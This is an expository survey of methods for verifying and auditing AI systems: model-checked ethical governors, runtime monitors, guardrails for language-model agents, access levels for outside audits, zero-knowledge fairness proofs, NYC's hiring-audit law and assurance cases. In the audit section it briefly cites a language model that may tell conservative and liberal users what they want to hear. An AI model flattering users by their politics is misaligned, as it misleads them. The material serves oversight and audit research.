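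The layer simulates the outcome of each task the robot could do next. If every task would leave the person in danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could step into the person's path. This improves on a governor that can only veto actions, because a robot sometimes has to act to prevent harm. In the experiments, the robot intercepted the "person" even at some risk to itself and when it had orders to go elsewhere.

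For the proof, the model checker replaced the simulator with every possible result of comparing the tasks. The property for the first law amounts to

$$\Box\big(\text{chosen}(a) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{safer}(b,a)\big)$$

where $\Box$ means "at every moment" and $\text{safer}(b,a)$ means that the simulator rates task $b$ as safer for the person than task $a$. Two more properties covered obedience and self-preservation. With two tasks to choose from, each proof took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states. With three, the checker was still running after a week, and the researchers stopped it.

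They then assumed that the comparisons are consistent, so that if A is safer than B and B is safer than C, A is safer than C. This cut the number of cases enough to finish the proofs, which took 64 to 76 hours each and covered 1,708,076 states. The assumption also ruled out a failure in which the comparisons form a circle with no best task and the layer chooses nothing.

Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks enough to verify the layer, but the robot compared five in the interception experiments. The layer compares tasks in pairs, so the result probably extends to five, though the model checker did not prove this. The proof also covers a translation of the layer's Python code rather than the code itself. The checker in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) avoids this gap by examining the same code that the robot will run. Dennis, Fisher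 and colleagues (2019) have put the files for the Asimov proofs in a public archive, so others can repeat the proofs.

### Monitors and logs

A *runtime monitor* checks whether the system follows the rules as it operates, and can also block or replace an action. It examines only the situations that occur, so it avoids the week-long searches, but it can't show in advance that the system will always be able to obey the rules.

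*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime monitor that enforces nine SLEEC rules on a robot that helps people with diabetes follow a diet and exercise programme. For example, if a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why they can't eat yet. If their blood glucose is low, it instead brings an approved snack and informs the nurse. In 750 tests with random conditions, the monitor selected the correct response every time. It added 76.1 milliseconds on average, of which evaluating the rules took 1.68.

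"Correct" here means what the rules require, which may not be what their writers intended. For example, if a patient isn't ready for a meal, one rule requires the robot to remind them to eat, with three exceptions in this order: it gently wakes a sleeping patient, informs the nurse if the patient is in REM sleep, and alerts the nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). In De Sanctis and colleagues' logic, each exception applies only if all the earlier ones do. The robot therefore alerts the nurse to the risk of hypoglycaemia only if the patient is in REM sleep, and a patient who is awake and at risk gets a reminder to eat.

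The tests could not expose this problem because the expected answers came from the same logic. In Calinescu and colleagues' language, the last exception that applies takes priority over the others, so the same wording would alert the nurse. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) finds a related problem, that a rule with several exceptions becomes logically inconsistent if "unless" simply means "or". Four experts reviewed the nine rules, but all were computing researchers who had published on SLEEC rules, and a nurse might have asked about the patient who was awake.

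Monitors can also test the assumptions behind a proof. If Bremner and colleagues' robot received circular comparisons, a monitor could report that the robot was operating outside the verified conditions.

A rule layer can also log its reasons. Bremner and colleagues' "ethical black box" keeps a time-stamped record of the facts the layer held, the tasks it compared, their scores and the rule it applied. This gives accident investigators the logged reasons that the upper levels of IEEE 7001 require. The log is also faithful, because the recorded rule is the one that ran. But it can't explain how the learned component produced the layer's input. The bank's log could show that the layer accepted a refusal because the score was well below the cut-off, but not why the score was so low.

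### A shared vocabulary in IEEE 7007

Rules, monitors and logs are easier to audit if they use the same terms in the same sense. IEEE 7007-2021 supplies an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023) explains how the ontology connects its concepts. An agent perceives a situation and selects a plan, whose actions should satisfy certain norms. A monitor may detect a violation, after which someone assigns responsibility. Under the ontology, no one can assign that responsibility to a robot acting alone, because it has neither legal personality nor moral agency.

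One example is a robot that advises flood-response teams under two norms. It must recommend sending emergency services to areas at high risk, and it must not recommend evacuating people into an unsafe area. A computer can apply the second norm once it is written as a rule in the ontology's terms: if an evacuation's destination is unsafe, the prohibition becomes active and disables that action. An auditor could then ask which norm a plan had to satisfy and which data an explanation used.

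Like IEEE 7000, IEEE 7007 doesn't prescribe what is ethical. It also doesn't specify how to build a system. Developers who use OWL, a common ontology language, may lose some of the standard's precision because OWL can only approximate its logical definitions.

### Rules for language-model agents

Language-model agents use software tools to take actions such as changing an airline booking, so a rule layer can check each action before it runs. The checks are fast. In *AgentSpec* (2025), they took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for agents that write code, whose runs lasted about 25 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for agents that act in a physical setting, whose runs lasted about 10 seconds.

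Turning written instructions into formal rules takes longer than checking a run against them. *VIGIL* (2026) took an average of 4.38 seconds per agent run. A single language model call to translate the instructions took 92.5% of that time, and the check itself took 0.27 seconds. This design puts a learned component back into the part that people have to trust, because even a correct solver will enforce the wrong rule if the translation is wrong. For a short list of important rules, a person should check the translation once and then keep it fixed.

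*Soteria* (2026) combines verified plans with a monitor. On a benchmark of airline tasks, it broke no rules in five runs and completed an average of 50.8% of the tasks. The success rate rose to 60.0% when it could retry its planning up to eight times instead of three. Even with the limit of three, it completed more tasks than an agent with no guardrail, though not clearly more than one using AgentSpec. An agent that did nothing might also break no rules, so a report of perfect compliance should include the success rate.

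*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking forbidden actions can raise an agent's task success, because some of these actions silently corrupt the records and make the task impossible to finish.

### Objections to the design

The most obvious weakness is perception. A care robot with perfect rules will still leave someone on the floor if it doesn't detect the fall. Arkin's group called it "a major assumption" that the weapon could identify targets accurately in war. De Sanctis and colleagues supplied simulated conditions instead of using their robot's sensors.

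Separating the rules does at least make this risk measurable. Suppose the fall detector, the assent recogniser and the responsiveness check are each wrong in 2% of falls. If the rule layer is correct and the robot carries out its orders, then

$$P(\text{rule broken}) \le 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.06$$

whether or not the errors tend to occur together. Engineers can test each detector on its own and work on the worst one. A single learned system that went straight from camera images to actions would offer no such breakdown. The bound is only as good as the test data, though, and 6% is far too high for emergencies.

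Another objection is that no list of rules covers every case. LEGOS-SLEEC can show that a rule set fails to prevent a harm, but only if someone has listed that harm. The AgentSpec paper also warns of overfitting, where rules fit the cases they were written for and little else. Supporters can reply that a gap in explicit rules is easier to repair, since the team can add a rule and repeat the proof without retraining the model. This reply works well for a care robot with nine rules and a nurse nearby, but less well for a general-purpose agent whose tasks nobody can list. Even for robots, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) calls an ethical review of the entire system "essential".

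Some values also apply to many decisions together. The bank's minimum approval ratio of 0.8 covers thousands of decisions, and no single refusal violates it. The bank could still run the sequential betting test on its decisions and add a rule to the layer that sends every proposed refusal to a loan officer once the test raises an alarm. A model checker can verify this rule easily, because the alarm is one more yes-or-no input to the layer. But the layer shouldn't correct the ratio directly. If it approved the next few applicants from group B regardless of their finances, it would breach individual fairness.

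## How can an outsider check a system without full access?

The bank can run nearly all the checks described so far on its own model. A regulator, a campaign group or a rejected applicant's expert depends on what the bank lets them see. If they can only submit test applications, they can estimate approval rates and find examples of unequal treatment, but they need the model's internal numbers or the bank's records to support stronger claims. A bank that wants to keep these secret can sometimes offer a cryptographic proof instead. Such proofs work for simple models, but for large neural networks they are still too slow or too imprecise to establish fairness.

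### What each kind of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the kinds of access in the table. The claims about the loan model are illustrations.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A claim that it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submits inputs and sees outputs | The model approves 38% of these test applicants from group B |
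| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | The model was almost undecided about many of the people it refused |
| White-box | The model's weights (its internal numbers) and all intermediate calculations, with the ability to retrain it | No two applicants who differ only in sex get different decisions |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests | The developers kept the test applications out of the training data |

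Queries are good at revealing failures. If two applications differ only in sex and the model reliably approves one and refuses the other, the auditor has proved unequal treatment without further access. But queries can rarely show that no such pair exists, because most models have too many possible inputs to try. A dishonest owner can also make the system look fairer to a query-only auditor than it is to customers.

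With white-box access, an auditor can run the verifiers that prove fairness, or search for failures much more efficiently. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that may tell conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. An auditor who can only query the model has to look for flattery in its answers, but one with white-box access can also train a classifier to detect the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model is less likely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics, though the classifier may also be too weak to detect them. Casper and colleagues admit that these methods are imperfect.

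An auditor can find some faults only by checking the records. If the training data listed late payers as defaulters, as in an earlier example, the model would behave as its developers intended and its weights would look normal. The auditor would need the original payment histories to find the mistake.

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, since readers can't interpret a clean result without knowing it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit. Query access gives concrete evidence about the particular system, works for any design and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper also holds that the results are sure to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if customers get the same model as the auditor, which an auditor with only query access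 can't verify.

Auditors of the most advanced general-purpose models have often had little more than this minimum. As of January 2026, they rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) attributes this to competition, which has made companies more secretive, but notes that some developers publish their models for anyone to test.

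One proposal is to match access to the size of a change to the system. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that queries and minimal information may be enough for a minor update, while a release with much greater capabilities may call for grey-box access and substantial information. The bank could adopt a similar rule, allowing queries after each monthly retraining and giving full access whenever it changes the model's design or data sources.

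The labels "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" are not fully standardized. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigations after an incident, defines "grey-box" as access to logs, prompts and records of the system's actions, but not to the model's internals. By that definition, a bank that screens applicants with a supplier's language model has only grey-box access to its own system, and an outside regulator typically starts with black-box access. An audit report should list what the auditor received, because a label alone is ambiguous.

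### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies have good reasons to limit access. A competitor who obtained the bank's weights could copy its model. Weights can also reveal information about the people in the training data and make a system easier to attack, as Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified but Private*. In their example, a hospital can't disclose its model because the weights may reveal patients' health information. In 2021 Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

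Casper and colleagues argue that leaks can be guarded against because auditors can examine a model without taking a copy away. A company could let auditors run their analyses remotely on its own servers, or give them a mock model for developing tests, which the company would then run on the real one. Auditors could also work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts and professional rules could bind AI auditors to confidentiality, as they already do in finance. They add that a company's own staff may be the bigger risk, because rivals regularly try to recruit them.

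This is a strong reply for a bank, which already shows confidential accounts to financial auditors. Remote access still has unsolved problems. Casper and colleagues concede that outsiders can reconstruct a model's weights from some kinds of output, and that nobody yet knows how to design an interface that is both flexible and secure. None of these arrangements would let a rejected applicant check anything herself. She would have to trust the auditor and trust that the audited model was the one that rejected her.

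### How a zero-knowledge proof of fairness works

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. In a standard illustration, you have a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend, and you want to prove to him that their colours differ. He hides the balls behind his back, decides whether to swap them, shows them again and asks you whether he did. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 right answers he can be confident that the colours differ, though he still doesn't know which ball is red.

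When the proof is about a model, the hidden facts are the model's weights, and the statement to be proved is about a calculation that uses them. An owner who made a false step in the calculation would almost certainly fail the verifier's random challenges. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) uses such proofs to check the gap in approval rates. Its method works as follows for the loan model.

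1. **Commitment.** The bank encodes its weights in a *commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. The auditor can't read the weights from it, and the bank can't change them later without detection.
2. **Proof of fairness.** The bank also commits to a set of test applications. It proves that each decision on them came from the committed model, and keeps hidden counts of the applicants and approvals in each group. It then proves that
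$$\left|\frac{c_A}{N_A}-\frac{c_B}{N_B}\right|\le\theta$$
where $c$ is the number of approvals in a group, $N$ is the number of applicants and $\theta$ is a public limit. With 500 approvals out of 1,000 in group A and 380 out of 1,000 in group B, the bank could prove that the gap is at most 15 points, but could not prove that it is at most five.
3. **Receipts.** When a real applicant gets a decision, she and the bank sign a record of it, and she sends the auditor a scrambled fingerprint of the record. The auditor can't read her application from the fingerprint, but would notice if the bank later altered the record.
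4. **Audit.** The bank commits to all its records and proves that the gap among real applicants is within the limit. The auditor then picks random records from each group. For each one, the bank proves that the committed model made the decision and that the record matches the fingerprint.

The bank could instead attach a full proof to every decision, but that would take far too long for most models. Checking a random sample is nearly as good. Suppose the bank falsifies some recorded decisions to make the gap look smaller by $\varepsilon$. At least one group's approval rate must then be wrong by $\varepsilon/2$ or more, so the bank must have falsified at least that share of the group's records. If the auditor checks $\nu$ records from each group, the probability of catching the bank is

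$$p \ge 1-\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{\nu}$$

With 3,800 records from each group, a bank that hid one percentage point would escape detection about five times in a billion, and one that hid a quarter of a point would escape at most 0.9% of the time.

### How large a model can these systems handle?

The main systems prove different things, so their speeds are not directly comparable.

| System | What it proves | Model and time to produce the proof |
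|---|---|---|
| FairProof (2024) | Applicants similar to this one get the same decision, whatever their protected attribute | Up to ten hidden neurons; about 1.2 minutes per applicant on German credit data |
| OATH (2024) | The gap in approval rates is within a chosen limit | Logistic regression; about 83 minutes to audit 7,600 decisions |
| FairZK (2025) | The gap in approval rates is below a calculated bound | 47 million parameters; 343 seconds |
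| PANDA (2026) | Small changes to one input can't change the decision | 2.9 million parameters; about 4 to 6 minutes |

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each applicant a personal certificate containing a distance within which her other details could change without her protected attribute affecting the decision. To find this distance, the software searches outwards from her application for the nearest point where the decision could flip, repeats the search for each value of the attribute, and takes the smallest result. The number of regions it may have to examine grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so the networks in the paper are small. In tests, models that the researchers had trained to be less fair got smaller distances. An applicant can't do much with the number alone, so someone would still have to decide how large a distance is acceptable.

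OATH handles larger models because it can use any existing method of proving that a model produced a given output. An applicant waits only about a quarter of a second longer for the receipt, but the audit is slow. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate that the audit takes 9.7 seconds for each decision served. That average appears to cover about a million decisions, so the whole audit would take more than 100 days on the laptop they used. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) estimate in *FairZK* that OATH would need about four days for a network with only 62,000 parameters.

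FairZK is much faster because it doesn't run the model on any applicants. It calculates a bound on the gap from the weights and some summary statistics about the population, which could come from a census. For a logistic regression, a weighted sum that an S-shaped curve turns into a probability, the bound is

$$\frac14\left|\sum_i w_i\delta_i\right|+\frac12\sum_i|w_i|\Delta_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of input $i$, $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and $\Delta_i$ is the furthest that anyone lies from their own group's average. Suppose income is the only input, with a weight of 4. If the averages differ by 0.1 and nobody is more than 0.5 from their group's average, the bound is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. The gap can't exceed 1, or 100 percentage points, so the proof is correct and completely uninformative.

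The same thing happened in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Three networks trained on census data had gaps of 13.8, 9.5 and 0.7 percentage points, and their bounds were 98.37, 56.99 and 54.79. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using the bound as a score for comparing models of the same design. It ranked these three correctly, but the scores were nearly equal for the networks with gaps of 9.5 and 0.7 points, so a regulator couldn't use it to enforce a five-point limit.

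PANDA, Zhong and colleagues' system, uses the method behind CROWN, a family of verifiers that includes the winner of the 2026 competition. The owner does the computationally heavy search for bounds privately, outside the proof, and then proves only that the results are valid. The bounds stay hidden because they could reveal information about the model. The largest networks tested classified handwritten digits, and the property checked was that slight changes to an image would not change its label. The only fairness test used a network with ten hidden neurons and took about 35 seconds, roughly half as long as FairProof. Real proofs would take somewhat longer, because the timings come from simpler versions of the building blocks that don't hide everything. PANDA also proves its results for a rounded version of the model. Zhong and colleagues found in experiments that rounding made little difference,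 but they did not prove it.

A bank that uses a simple scorecard could therefore adopt something like OATH now. For a large neural network, it would have to choose between an audit that may take months and a fast proof that gives almost no information about the size of the gap.

### What the proofs leave open

A valid zero-knowledge proof can still rest on badly chosen data. In OATH's first proof, the bank may choose the test applications itself, so it could pick applicants for whom the model looks fair. The later audit of real applicants would expose this, but only after the bank had refused some of them. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that six of nine published schemes, though not FairProof or OATH, are at least partly open to manipulation by model owners who know the audit data in advance. The remedy is fresh test data,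 independent of the model and its training data.

Even an audit of every real applicant misses people who never applied, perhaps because they heard that the bank refuses everyone in their district. The calculation also requires each applicant's group, and Franzese and colleagues assume that applicants enter their details truthfully and that the bank and the auditor don't collude.

The choice of fairness measure matters as much here as in an ordinary test. OATH lets the owner set a separate cut-off for each group to close the gap. Two applicants who differ only in their group could then get different decisions, which violates the individual fairness formula and may be unlawful. The proof would still be valid, because it concerns only the gap between groups. A bank could avoid this by using one cut-off for everyone, provided its model then met the limit.

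### New York City's experiment with outside audits

These techniques are useful only if the system's owner takes part. New York City's Local Law 144 has tested whether employers will take part in a much simpler kind of audit. The law covers software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law as one of the first in the world to require independent bias audits of algorithms.

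An employer that uses such a tool must commission an independent audit every year, post a summary on its website and give candidates at least ten business days' notice, as N'dure explains in *NYC Local Law 144*. The city has enforced these rules since 5 July 2023. Auditors compare the selection rates of groups defined by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, with the same kind of ratio as in the loan example. The law sets no minimum ratio, so if the loan model were a hiring tool, the employer could post its ratio of 0.76 and comply.

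In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no report uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

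The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the ratios in the reports were above 0.8, which might mean that hiring tools are mostly fair by this measure, or that employers with worse results found reasons not to publish them. Readers can't tell which from the 18 reports, however carefully the auditors worked.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law, Local Law 144. His auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's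 *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had particular trouble with employers that disclosed no AI use and posted no audit, according to a newsletter from the comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints are a poor way to find such employers, because candidates who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has committed to adopting most of the comptroller's recommendations. RiskTemplate counts 13 recommendations and expects them to push the department towards looking for violations itself.

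Better inspections would help, but inspectors also need to know which employers use screening software. The city could require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses software to screen candidates and, if so, which software. Inspectors could then check a random sample of these declarations against the employers' software contracts, without any access to the models.

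## How is the evidence combined into an argument that a system is acceptable?

A bank may have tested its loan model, proved something about it and passed an outside audit, but none of these results establishes on its own that the model treats applicants fairly. An assurance case combines such results into a structured argument that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Writing one makes it easier to find gaps between the evidence and the conclusion. The conclusion still depends on judgements about fairness, and there is little evidence so far that writing assurance cases leads to better systems.

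### The parts of an assurance case

The argument has a claim at the top, such as "this control system is acceptably safe to operate". A statement of context describes the system, its intended use and the meaning of terms such as "acceptably safe". The sub-claims below the claim should together be enough to establish it, and they may have sub-claims of their own. The bottom level is the evidence, such as test reports, proofs and minutes of meetings.

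The reasoning that links these parts needs as much attention as the parts. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the word *warrant* for whatever justifies moving from evidence to a claim. In an example from *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021), you hear a knock and conclude that your friend is very likely at the door, which is reasonable only if you were expecting your friend at that time. Similarly, a high approval ratio supports the claim that a loan model treats two groups alike only if the ratio is a suitable measure and the test applicants resemble real ones. Test reports often leave out such warrants, but writing them down lets critics challenge them.

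The argument is always *defeasible*, meaning that a new objection or new evidence can overturn it.

The method comes from safety engineering. A public inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform led Britain's offshore industry to adopt safety cases, according to *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022). In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way of drawing the arguments in safety cases as diagrams. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 also requires safety cases, because vehicle electronics are growing more complex.

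### Starting from a goal such as fairness

Burr and Leslie extend the method from safety to goals such as fairness and explainability. A team reflects on its goals and the properties the system needs, acts to produce those properties, and then justifies its claims with evidence of what it did. The team repeats these steps from project planning until the model is updated or retired, so it doesn't have to invent an argument at the end.

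Their example is a hypothetical tool that sorts incoming hospital patients by how likely their condition is to worsen. The team's first draft of the top claim is that the tool "helps advance health equity". This is too vague, so the team specifies who will use the tool and in what setting, and defines equity.

One sub-claim is that a panel of experts checked the data for *diagnostic access bias*, which arises when some people have poorer access to healthcare and the records therefore misstate how common a disease is among them. Burr and Leslie point out that this sub-claim needs evidence and can't support the top claim alone. Minutes would show that the panel met, but the team would also need the panel's findings to argue that the bias is small. If the team trains the model under a fairness constraint, it must also justify that constraint, for instance by showing that a representative group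 of stakeholders and experts chose it.

Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024), in *Fair by design*, present a later version called Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance. It includes a map of fairness questions for 12 stages of a system's life and open-source software for building the argument. They apply it to a system designed to help clinicians predict which people with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure.

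This exercise turned up several ordinary technical choices that nobody had defended on grounds of fairness:

- The developers narrowed 476,000 patient records to 42,000 and kept the 20 measurements that appeared most often.
- They filled in missing values with the average for other patients.
- They chose four learning algorithms because these were among the most common in diabetes research.
- They measured performance with the default metrics of their software, accuracy and Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for lucky guesses.

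Neither metric compares one group of patients with another. Filling gaps with averages could also hide a group's high risk if its records are the least complete. Kaas and colleagues say that a fairness case would have to justify these choices, but they don't claim that any of them was unfair. They don't present a finished case, so it is unclear whether the developers could have justified the choices.

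The map also covers people whom most fairness metrics leave out, such as clinicians, who may take the blame for a bad outcome whether they follow the system or overrule it. The case should therefore include evidence that clinicians had proper training and that somebody has the time and authority to monitor the system.

### Starting from what people could reasonably reject

Porter and colleagues want a single argument about whether using a system is acceptable overall, because separate checks of safety, privacy and fairness don't allow these to be weighed against each other. They call a use ethically acceptable if no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. The idea comes from social contract theory, especially the work of John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon.

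The argument has four main parts, one for each of four principles borrowed from medical ethics:

1. **Beneficence.** The team lists what each group gains from the system, how likely the gain is and how much it matters to that group.
2. **Non-maleficence.** It does the same for the risks of harm that remain after it has put controls in place.
3. **Autonomy.** It lists ways in which the system might manipulate or deceive people, act on factors they would not endorse, or leave them unable to refuse or stop it.
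4. **Justice.** It combines the three lists and asks whether the distribution is fair.

Transparency has a supporting role. The team must supply enough true, relevant and understandable information for others to check the rest.

Under the principle of justice, no group may bear risks without benefit, and a group that bears risks for only a slight benefit should receive compensation. The system also must not entrench existing inequalities. Finally, a multidisciplinary team and representatives of those affected try to reach what Rawls called *reflective equilibrium*. They move back and forth between ethical principles, practical facts and their judgements about the case, and adjust the plan until everyone can accept it. In a hypothetical robo-taxi service, the adjustments might include retraining for taxi drivers and public data on air quality.

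*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reports the first use of this pattern on a real system. Dora is an automated voice assistant that phones patients, most often after cataract surgery, and 12 British hospital trusts had commissioned it. Conventional evidence about it was good. In one study, it caught 94% of the patients an eye specialist would have flagged and correctly cleared 86% of the others. In another, 445 of the 742 patients who completed a call no longer needed an appointment.

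Participants in four workshops raised concerns that these figures don't address. If Dora handles the easy cases, clinicians may see only difficult ones and burn out sooner, and trainees may lose practice. Clinicians might also be held responsible for a system they had little chance to refuse and could hardly interrupt once calls began. Patients who are uncomfortable on the phone, or whose first language is not English, might get worse care. The team suggested offering patients a call from a person instead, giving them a contact number, and clarifying who is responsible for mistakes.

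These suggestions are useful, but the results are interim and come from discussions among the researchers themselves, including staff of Dora's developer. The most striking finding is about frontline clinicians, but Kaas and colleagues had yet to involve them as a group, which they planned to do along with patient representatives and regulators. The team also found no clearly unacceptable combination of risks and benefits, but only by assuming that the limits on people's autonomy were not "undue", and what counts as undue was still an open question.

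### Starting from users' requirements

Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, adapt a method of hazard analysis from safety engineering. They start with a loss that stakeholders would find unacceptable and work step by step towards a requirement that someone can check. For explanations, the chain runs roughly as follows:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Loss | The system can't give users an understandable reason for its choice |
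| Hazard | The explanation is wrong |
| Possible cause | The explanation method had the wrong settings |
| Constraint | The system must not give a wrong explanation |
| Requirement | The system displays how faithful its explanations are |
| Check | An algorithm measures faithfulness |

This goes further than the published outline of IEEE 7001, which doesn't require a "why" function to be tested for faithfulness. But the requirement is weaker than the constraint, because the constraint forbids wrong explanations and the requirement only makes the system display a score. A system could meet the requirement with a very low score. Laying out the steps in the chain at least lets a reviewer notice this gap, which the bank could close by adding a minimum score.

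The case study concerns an AI tool that shortlists job applicants. Its supplier answers a list of questions and supplies data for measuring fairness and faithfulness. An expert then accepts each answer or sends it back with comments. Zhou and Chen describe this workflow but report no measurements of the tool and no faults found through the process. Their study therefore shows that software can organise an assurance case, but it doesn't show that the case made hiring fairer.

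Another problem is whose requirements count. Zhou and Chen define users as those who rely on the system to inform their own decisions, which in a bank would be the loan officers. Loan applicants would have no category of their own and would presumably fall under the general public, which the analysis of stakeholders' goals leaves out.

### A short case for the loan model

Suppose the bank's top claim is that "for consumer loans in cities, version 7 of the screening model treats applicants fairly." The context defines "fairly" as a ratio of at least 0.8 between the groups' approval rates, and the same decision for any two applicants who differ only in their group. It also excludes the farming region, for which the bank has no test data.

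| Sub-claim | Evidence | Warrant |
|---|---|---|
| These criteria suit this market | The Value Register, with a date before testing began, and records of meetings with applicants, including their objections (process evidence) | The people affected influenced the criteria before anyone knew which ones the model would meet |
| The model meets the criteria | A test of approval rates on new applications, and a proof that changing only the group never changes a decision (behavioural evidence) | The sample represents city applicants, and the proof covers every allowed input |
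| The bank will detect and correct a later failure | A sequential test of live decisions, and a drill in which staff respond to an alarm (both kinds) | The test can detect a ratio below 0.8, and the staff have the authority to stop the model |

Suppose version 7 approves 500 of 1,000 test applicants from group A and 460 of 1,000 from group B. The ratio of B's approval rate to A's is 0.92, with a 95% interval of 0.84 to 1.01, so the model appears to pass.

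A reviewer then asks how the bank knew each applicant's group, and the bank admits that it guessed from surnames and addresses. If one in five of the people it placed in each group belongs to the other, and these errors are unrelated to the model's decisions, the best estimate of the true ratio falls to 0.87 and the interval widens to 0.75–1.01. Because the interval now includes 0.8, the claim that the model meets its criteria fails, and so does the top claim, until the bank deals with the doubt. It could do this by asking the test applicants for their group, where the law allows, and repeating the calculation.

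The objection also applies more broadly than the reviewer may have intended. If the sequential test uses the same guesses, the bank can't rely on it to detect a later failure either.

### Arguments written to persuade

The bank writes this case, chooses the evidence and wants to use the model. If it starts from the conclusion, it can easily collect support for it and overlook the rest. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Burr and Leslie recount that an independent review later called its safety case "riddled with errors". The case had missed the main dangers, and writing it had become a box-ticking exercise.

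Burr and Leslie reply that a team should begin the case while it is still planning the system and keep revising it. They also want outsiders to question the claims and the authors to answer, because an argument with visible steps is easier to criticise than a general assurance that a company takes ethics seriously. They attribute part of the Nimrod failure to the culture of the company that wrote the case. This is plausible, but it is a problem for the method if a case is reliable only when the company writing it already has a good culture, because people most need protection when the culture is poor.

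Independent challenge is therefore the stronger reply, although it depends on what outsiders can see and understand. Burr and Leslie acknowledge that trade secrets, limited technical knowledge and too many documents can all make this harder. They suggest a plain-language version for the public and access to sensitive evidence for independent auditors. In E-LENS, expert validators and regulators check the supplier's answers, and the supplier revises them until the checkers are satisfied. Zhou and Chen describe no point at which the checkers reject the system. A supplier could learn to write acceptable answers without changing the product, so a bank that wanted a more rigorous test might pay an outsider to write the best case against its model, then publish it alongside the case for the model.

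Another worry is that this takes too much work for a small organisation. Burr and Leslie answer that the effort should be proportionate to the risk, and that much of the evidence, such as impact assessments, may already exist. That seems fair for a bank, which could reuse most of the tests it has to run anyway.

### Confidence that doesn't add up

Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the three sub-claims about the loan model. If the sub-claims were independent, the reviewer should be $0.9^3$, or about 73%, confident that all three are true. But the reviewer can't assume independence, because two of the sub-claims may rely on the same guesses about applicants' groups. Without that assumption, the reviewer's confidence that all three are true could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

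Even this range may be too optimistic, since the case may have left out an important sub-claim. For example, people in group B might be avoiding the bank because they expect a refusal. The individual figures are also doubtful, because nobody can measure how often 0.8 is the right limit for fair lending in the way that engineers can measure how often a fall detector is wrong.

Zhou and Chen note that engineers have studied both numerical and qualitative ways to assess confidence in assurance cases. Burr and Leslie draw instead on the law, where a court asks whether evidence is relevant, whether it bears on something in dispute, and whether the rules admit it. Burr and Leslie want reviewers to judge each piece of evidence in relation to its claim, then whether each claim has enough support, and finally the case as a whole. They offer no general rule for how much evidence is enough, so two careful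 reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same case. The bank's regulator would probably learn more from a list of unanswered doubts than from a percentage.

### Trade-offs that evidence can't settle

Even with better evidence, the bank would still have to decide how to weigh refusing someone who would have repaid against lending to someone who defaults. Kaas and colleagues met the same problem with Dora, because patients' health, clinicians' skills and people's autonomy have no common unit. They leave this problem for future work.

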